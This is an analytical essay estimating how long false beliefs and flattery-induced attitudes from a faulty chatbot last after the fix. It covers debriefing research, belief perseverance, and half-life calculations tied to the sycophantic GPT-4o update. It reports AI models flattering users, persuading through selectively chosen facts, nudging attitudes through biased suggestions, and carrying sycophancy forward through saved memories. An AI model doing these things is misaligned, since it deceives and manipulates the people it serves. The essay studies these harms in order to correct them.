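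There is some evidence on how quickly ordinary fact-checks wear off, but it has recently become weaker. Coppock and colleagues ran eight experiments with about 17,600 people during the 2020 American election. Their 2023 article reported that 66% of a fact-check's effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%. The interval for the later estimate runs from −7% to 76%, so the effect may have disappeared completely by then.

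The later average also combines very different results. The researchers followed six topics for more than two weeks, and only one fact-check still had a detectable effect, which had barely faded.

A conversation might correct a false belief better than a fact-check. In Corbett and Tangen's study of psychology myths, about 55% of the debunking dialogue's effect remained after two months. But the study didn't test the dialogue on people who had just been persuaded to believe a myth.

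### Why researchers don't leave people misled

The American Psychological Association tells psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception as soon as possible and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021, *What happens after debriefing?*). Costello and colleagues followed this principle and, before participants left, debriefed everyone who had heard the case for a theory.

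That was the right thing to do, but it means the experiments can't show how long the false belief would have lasted on its own. For the same reason, most follow-up studies of AI persuasion track changes that researchers were willing to leave in place, such as doubts about a conspiracy theory or support for lower tuition fees. Harmful beliefs might last just as long, but researchers can rarely leave them uncorrected long enough to find out.

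Researchers have more freedom when the falsehood is trivial. In their second study, Greenspan and Loftus showed 439 students a video of a theft, then asked some of them leading questions implying that the thief had taken a camera (it was a wallet) and that a woman in the video wore a red jacket (it was grey). Afterwards the students got no debriefing, a typical one or an enhanced one. The typical debriefing said that the study had contained misinformation and explained why. The enhanced one also explained how memory errors arise and identified the camera as false, but did not mention the jacket.

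About a week later the researchers asked again, and only then told everyone the full truth. The table covers students who had accepted the falsehood at first, and gives the share who still did:

| Debriefing | Stolen camera | Red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced, naming only the camera | 18% | 74% |

The typical debriefing had little effect on students' responses about the camera and none on their responses about the jacket. After the enhanced debriefing, most students gave up the camera but stuck with the jacket about as often as students who had heard no correction. Evidently, knowing that some of the study's information was false didn't help them identify which parts.

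The 76% figure is for details of a stranger's clothing and property, planted by a single question, so it isn't an estimate for a belief that someone has spent an evening discussing with a chatbot. But it is one of the few figures from people whom nobody had corrected.

Corrections can also hold for a few days when the falsehood concerns a person's own life. In *Unringing the bell*, a 2024 study of implanted memories, 52% of participants came to believe in an event that the researchers had made up. A debriefing cut this to 7% immediately, and the figure was 8% among the 101 people who answered again three days later. False memories of the event faded more slowly than belief in it. Some people in such studies end up with a memory they no longer believe, like the man Greenspan and Loftus quote, who accepted that he had never ridden in a hot air balloon but still had images of doing so.

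### Beliefs that survived a full debriefing

A classic experiment had a much less encouraging result. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, a task they had never tried before. The researchers then told each student that she had done well or badly, a result they had chosen at random in advance.

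The researchers then explained to the students that their scores were fake. The false feedback still influenced how students rated their own ability, even though they now had no evidence of whether they were good at the task. It also influenced impressions of other people's ability. Distrust of the researchers doesn't seem to be the reason, because *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the students had understood and accepted the debriefing.

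Psychologists call this belief perseverance, and the usual explanation is that people look for causes. A student who hears that she did well may recall, correctly, that friends confide in her and that she reads a lot of novels. When the researcher takes back the score, the student still has these memories, and they still seem like evidence that she is perceptive.

Anderson and colleagues examined the role of such explanations directly. Participants read two case studies suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some also wrote down why this might be so. After learning that the case studies were fictitious, participants still tended to believe in the relationship, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had thought of an explanation for it.

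This would also explain why a different debriefing worked better in 1975. The researchers told some of the undergraduates about perseverance as well as the fake scores, explaining how people can hold on to an impression after its basis has gone and that this could be happening to them. This "process" debriefing generally removed the effect. It gave students a reason to distrust their supporting memories as well as the score, since they would probably have found equally good memories to support the opposite result.

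In her dissertation, Miketta found something similar with false negative feedback. People who received it reported lower well-being and were more inclined to see hostility in others. Her results suggest that debriefing did not undo the harm, even though participants had good reason to welcome the news that the feedback was false.

### Which result fits flattery?

A flattered user is more like the students with fake scores than the people who heard false evidence for a conspiracy theory. When the chatbot approved of the man walking out of a family dinner, it may not have made any factual claim that someone could rebut. He supplied the reasons himself and probably had most of them before he opened the app.

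Flattery may therefore be harder to correct than the fake scores. The students had no opinion of their skill at judging suicide notes before they received their scores, so discrediting the scores should have left them without one. The man at the dinner already thought he was right. If he learns that the chatbot agrees with everybody, he can discount its opinion and still believe he was right.

The conspiracy experiments are a better guide when the model used false statements to justify agreeing with someone, for instance that his tablets have no effect, because a correction can identify the false statement and explain why it is wrong.

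A change in belief is harder to undo when the evidence behind it was accurate but one-sided. In a third study, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to argue for the theory using only accurate information. Only 6% of its supporting claims were false, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. A debrief that only rebuts false claims would have little to correct. It would need to explain how the model chose its facts. The woman whose chatbot picked out five curt emails would need the same explanation.

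All of this is inferred from experiments on other things. The perseverance studies are old, and they tested the effect of a score from a researcher, not agreement from a chatbot that people may have consulted for months. Researchers who study flattery could easily get direct evidence by repeating their main questions after the debriefing and again a month later.

### Lists, warnings and conversations

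The Trump and Kirk experiments also tested a simpler correction. Instead of talking to the model, some participants read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the shooting, with sources. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that the dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theory by 5.6 points more than the list did after the Trump shooting (interval 1.5 to 9.7), and by 6.5 points more after the Kirk shooting (3.4 to 9.5). The dialogue's advantage over an irrelevant chat was only about a point larger than its advantage over the list, so the list can have had little effect.

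But a written correction could work reasonably well without a conversation if it addresses what the particular person believes. The list was the same for everyone, whatever they believed about the shooting. In *Just the Facts*, a single message about the participant's own theory had most of the effect of a full dialogue.

General warnings have a mixed record. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's attitudes moved towards it. Most didn't notice the bias. According to the study's abstract, as quoted on the research blog beSpacific, the suggestions had more influence than similar ones presented as static text, and warning people about the bias, either before or after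 they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

Warnings worked better in the first two of the three experiments on tissue pictures. Vicente and Matute told some people how often the AI was wrong, or only that it could be wrong. These people made fewer mistakes and followed the biased advice less than people who got no warning.

This could be because people can check a label by counting the dark cells in the picture, but have no comparable way to check a suggested sentence about a social issue. By the time a late warning arrives, the writer has also put the suggested argument into her own essay. If Anderson and colleagues are right about explanations, telling her then where the argument came from is less likely to change her mind.

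### What a patch leaves out

Fixing a model without telling its users doesn't correct the answers it already gave them. They may get a different answer if they raise the subject again, but people who consider a matter settled have little reason to ask.

A public announcement, like OpenAI's posts about the GPT-4o update, is better than none, but it most resembles the typical debriefing in Greenspan and Loftus's study. OpenAI told everyone that the model had flattered people, but left each user to work out which of her own conversations were affected.

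To correct users' beliefs, a fix would have to include a message telling each person who used the faulty version what it got wrong in their case. If the model had stated something false, the message should name the statement and rebut it. If the model had only agreed with the user, the message could say that it would have agreed with the other side too, and that any reasons the user has thought of since then are worth re-examining. Greenspan and Loftus cite earlier research in which corrections worked better when people heard them more than once and were given another account of what happened. One message is probably too few if half of a fact-check's effect can disappear in a week.

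A company could automate much of this because it often still has the conversations. In the debrief by Costello and colleagues, a second model read the transcript and answered it point by point. Using this method would require a model to search people's most private chats for mistakes, which many users would object to. It also can't reach people who have deleted their history or closed their account. The correcting model can also be wrong, as when Gemini told people that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered.

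In the fourth study by Costello and colleagues, the researchers gave the corrective conversation to everyone, including people whose model had argued against the conspiracy theory. Those people kept their new doubts about the theory, which eases the worry that sending corrections widely might shake accurate beliefs.

Trust could be a bigger obstacle. In the first study, people who had just heard the case for a conspiracy theory said they trusted AI more than before, which may have helped the second model correct the first. But users who learn from the news that a chatbot has been flattering them may be less willing to believe its correction. Greenspan and Loftus mention the same difficulty in the laboratory, where participants who have just learned they were deceived may suspect that the debriefing is also a deception.

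Participants also had to go through the debrief before they could finish the study, whereas users can delete a company's message unread. If a fifth of the misled users read the message and it corrected all of them, the other four fifths would still hold the false belief.

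## How much of the effect falls after the fix?

No study seems to have measured how much of a faulty chatbot's total harm comes after the fix, but an illustrative calculation gives a rough idea. The calculation doesn't come from any published work. Its fading rates come from the experiments on political opinions, and the rest is simplified.

Suppose 1,000 people a day each have one conversation with the faulty chatbot, and every conversation has the same immediate effect, which then fades. We can add up these effects in full-effect days. One full-effect day is one person holding the whole immediate effect for one day, or half of it for two days.

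### If the effect fades at a constant rate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect fades at a constant rate, its half-life is about 23 days. The share remaining after $t$ days is $e^{-t/T}$, where $T$ is the half-life divided by 0.693, or about 33 days. Adding up this share over all later days gives $T$, so the total effect of each conversation is equivalent to about 33 days at full strength.

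Now take a conversation that happened $s$ days before the fix. Its effect has already shrunk to $e^{-s/T}$, and the same fraction of its full-effect days is still to come. If the fault lasted $W$ days with equally many conversations on each, the average of that fraction is the share of the total effect that falls after the fix:

$$\frac{1}{W}\int_0^W e^{-s/T}\,ds=\frac{T}{W}\left(1-e^{-W/T}\right)$$

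| Length of the fault | Conversations | Full-effect days in total | Of these, after the fix | Share after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 4,000 | 132,000 | 124,000 | 94% |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 990,000 | 650,000 | 66% |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 3.0 million | 1.0 million | 34% |
| 1 year | 365,000 | 12.0 million | 1.1 million | 9% |

The sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for roughly four days. Hardly any of the beliefs it shaped had time to fade before it was fixed, so nearly all of the effect came after the fix. When a fault lasts a year, most of the conversations happen so long before the fix that their effects have ended by then.

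The percentages are misleading on their own because 94% of a small total can be much less than 9% of a large one. The four-day fault involves about one ninetieth as many conversations as the year-long fault, so it does about one ninetieth as much damage. Even counting only the damage after the fix, it does about one ninth as much.

One ninetieth can still be a lot if the chatbot is popular. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. With that many users, a four-day fault in ChatGPT would do about as much total damage as a year-long fault in a chatbot with 5.5 million weekly users, if people used both in the same way.

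### Faster and slower fading

The half-life may not be 23 days. In the tuition experiment, 57% of the change in the average answer remained after five weeks, which corresponds to a half-life of about 43 days. With that half-life, the share of the effect that falls after the fix would be 97% for the four-day fault and 17% for the year-long one.

The effect of political advertising fades much faster. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched records of American television advertisements with about 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign. They estimated that the advertisements' effect had a half-life of about four days. If a chatbot's influence faded that fast, 72% of the effect of a four-day fault would come after the fix, but only 2% of the effect of a year-long one. For elections below the presidential level, they found half-lives of one to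 two days. At those rates, between a third and just over half of a four-day fault's effect would come after the fix.

The result for short faults holds up fairly well. Most of the effect comes after the fix, unless the effect fades within a day or two.

The half-life depends on the curve that researchers fit. Hill and colleagues get 11 days for the presidential advertisements if they assume a constant rate of fading, but 2 days from the same data if they use a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. The flattening curves fitted slightly better, so a constant rate is a doubtful assumption even for advertisements, where there is far more data than for chatbots.

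### If a small part of the effect lasts

Hill and colleagues suggest that the effect levels off because people form opinions in two ways. Most people answer from what they remember, so an advertisement stops affecting their answers once they forget it. Others form an overall judgement and keep it after they forget the advertisement. The researchers didn't observe these processes directly, but the explanation fits a large effect that disappears quickly and a small one that stays.

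The two-part curve for political opinions has the same form. Here 15% of the effect is permanent, and the other 85% halves every 17 days. A permanent effect adds up to an infinite total, so the count has to stop somewhere. Over the first year after a conversation, the two parts give:

$$0.15\times 365+0.85\times\frac{17}{0.693}\approx 55+21=76\ \text{full-effect days}$$

That equals about two and a half months of the full effect, compared with 33 days under the constant rate. About 70% of it comes from the small lasting part. If the conversation moved someone by 13 points on a 100-point scale, this part is only about 2 points, which is hard to notice on any given day. But it lasts all 365 days, while the large part is mostly gone after two months.

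Unfortunately, the lasting part is also what researchers know least about. If whatever Hackenburg and colleagues still found after five to ten months is permanent, their confidence interval allows a lasting part of anywhere from about 3% to 26%. In this table, the half-life of the fading part varies so that every row still has about 40% of the effect left after a month:

| Lasting part | Half-life of the rest | Full-effect days per conversation, first year | Share after the fix, 4-day fault | Share after the fix, 1-year fault |
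|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 days | 33 | 94% | 9% |
| 3% | 22 days | 41 | 95% | 20% |
| 15% | 17 days | 76 | 97% | 38% |
| 26% | 12 days | 108 | 98% | 44% |

The result hardly changes for the four-day fault but changes a great deal for the year-long one. The damage per conversation also changes a great deal, and is more than two and a half times as large in the last row as in the 3% row. All four rows look the same in a follow-up after one month, so we can't use one to determine which row is closest to the truth.

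Whether the lasting part is permanent matters less, at least within the first year. The other curve that matched the political results has no permanent part and fades ever more slowly. It gives 83 full-effect days per conversation and also puts 38% of a year-long fault's effect after the fix. Counting the first two years after each conversation, instead of only the first, makes a bigger difference. With a lasting part of 15%, it raises the share that falls after the fix from 38% to 64%.

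Some effects may not follow any of these curves. With a 23-day half-life, about 66% of an effect should remain after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* found no loss over that time, though its interval was wide enough to include a loss of a third. Validation is a bigger worry, because if its effect grows after the conversation, an even larger share would fall after the fix.

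### What a fast fix does and doesn't do

Fixing the fault a day sooner prevents 1,000 faulty conversations. That avoids 33,000 full-effect days under the constant rate, or 76,000 if 15% of the effect is lasting. The reduction is the same whether the fault would have lasted four days or a year. Preventing a conversation also avoids all of its effect, which no correction can do, because someone who never had the conversation has nothing to unlearn.

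Even a partial fix helps if it comes sooner. Late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery while it prepared the full rollback. OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much this helped. If a change like that halved the effect of each conversation held on the last of four days, it would cut the total effect by an eighth.

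In the four-day example, people who had their conversation before the fix still account for 124,000 full-effect days after it. The share of the effect that falls after the fix is as high as 94% because the company acted before much time had passed, so it isn't a sign that the fast fix failed. Users were still affected after the four days it took to repair the model.

Only a correction aimed at those people can reduce what remains, and its urgency depends on whether part of the effect lasts. If the effect fades at the constant rate, half of the remaining effect of a four-day fault has occurred within 23 days of the fix, so a correction sent then can prevent at most half of what an immediate one could. If 15% of the effect lasts, 79% of the remaining effect in the first year is still to come at that point. A late correction is then well worth sending, provided its own effect doesn't wear off.

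### Repeated conversations

The calculation so far assumes one conversation per person, but many people use a chatbot every day. If each new conversation adds its full effect to the earlier ones, the formula still holds, and 30 conversations have the same total effect whether 30 people have one each or one person has all 30. The effects can't keep adding up this way for long, because ratings stop at 100.

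At the other extreme, each conversation might only restore the effect to its full size. A daily user then feels the full effect until the fix, when it begins to fade. Under the constant rate, a four-day fault causes 4 + 33 = 37 full-effect days for this person, and a year-long fault causes 365 + 33 = 398. The shares of the effect that fall after the fix hardly change (89% and 8%), but the four-day fault now does about one eleventh of the damage of the year-long one, instead of one ninetieth. For regular users, a quick fix therefore reduces the damage by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of faulty conversations.

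Nobody knows which extreme is closer to the truth. The *Talk2AI* dataset (2026) may help, because it covers 770 Italian adults over four waves of persuasive conversations with AI and records how far each session persuaded them.

The fault may also persist after the fix in the notes a chatbot has saved about its user. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested AI agents that save information for later tasks. When an agent had saved a user's claim, it failed 43.4% of later tasks in a different domain, compared with 17.8% when the claim stayed in the original chat. If a company replaces the model but keeps the notes, the new model could repeat some of the old errors. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

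### Other people, and the few who keep everything

People also repeat what a chatbot told them. If each person passes on a fifth of the effect to someone else, who passes on a fifth of that, and so on, the total grows by a quarter:

$$1+0.2+0.2^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.2}=1.25$$

The fifth is invented, and a striking rumour could spread much further than a grievance about a manager. People pass things on after the conversation, so their retelling also moves more of the effect past the date of the fix. The fix doesn't stop them, because they no longer need the chatbot.

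The total is also the same whether everyone keeps 15% of the effect or 15% of people keep all of it, but the second case is more likely to lead someone to act.

Some evidence suggests that lasting change is concentrated in a minority of people. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman on attitudes to urban growth. Strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had gone three weeks later. It lasted in a small group who scored highest on a test of how inclined people are to think hard about arguments. If chatbots affect opinions the same way, the users who stay misled could be some of the most thoughtful ones, and a company might not think to look for them in that group.

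### Acts and deadlines

The calculation gives every full-effect day the same weight, so it poorly describes decisions that outlast the belief behind them. Adding those decisions to the total wouldn't help, because there is no sensible way to convert a lost job into points on a belief scale.

Elections are a clear case because everyone votes on the same day. Hill and colleagues compared advertising with county results from 2000 to test whether short-lived opinions affect votes. Per viewing, ads from the day before the election had about 28 times as much impact as those from the preceding six weeks. Opinions that would mostly have faded within the week still affected how people voted.

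For a deadline like this, only the effect present on the day matters. Suppose the company fixes a four-day fault on the eve of an election, and another company fixed a year-long fault six months earlier. If the effect fades at the constant rate, the four-day fault leaves the equivalent of about 3,800 people at full effect on election day, and the year-long fault about 140. If 15% of the effect lasts, the four-day fault leaves about 3,700 and the year-long fault about 55,000.
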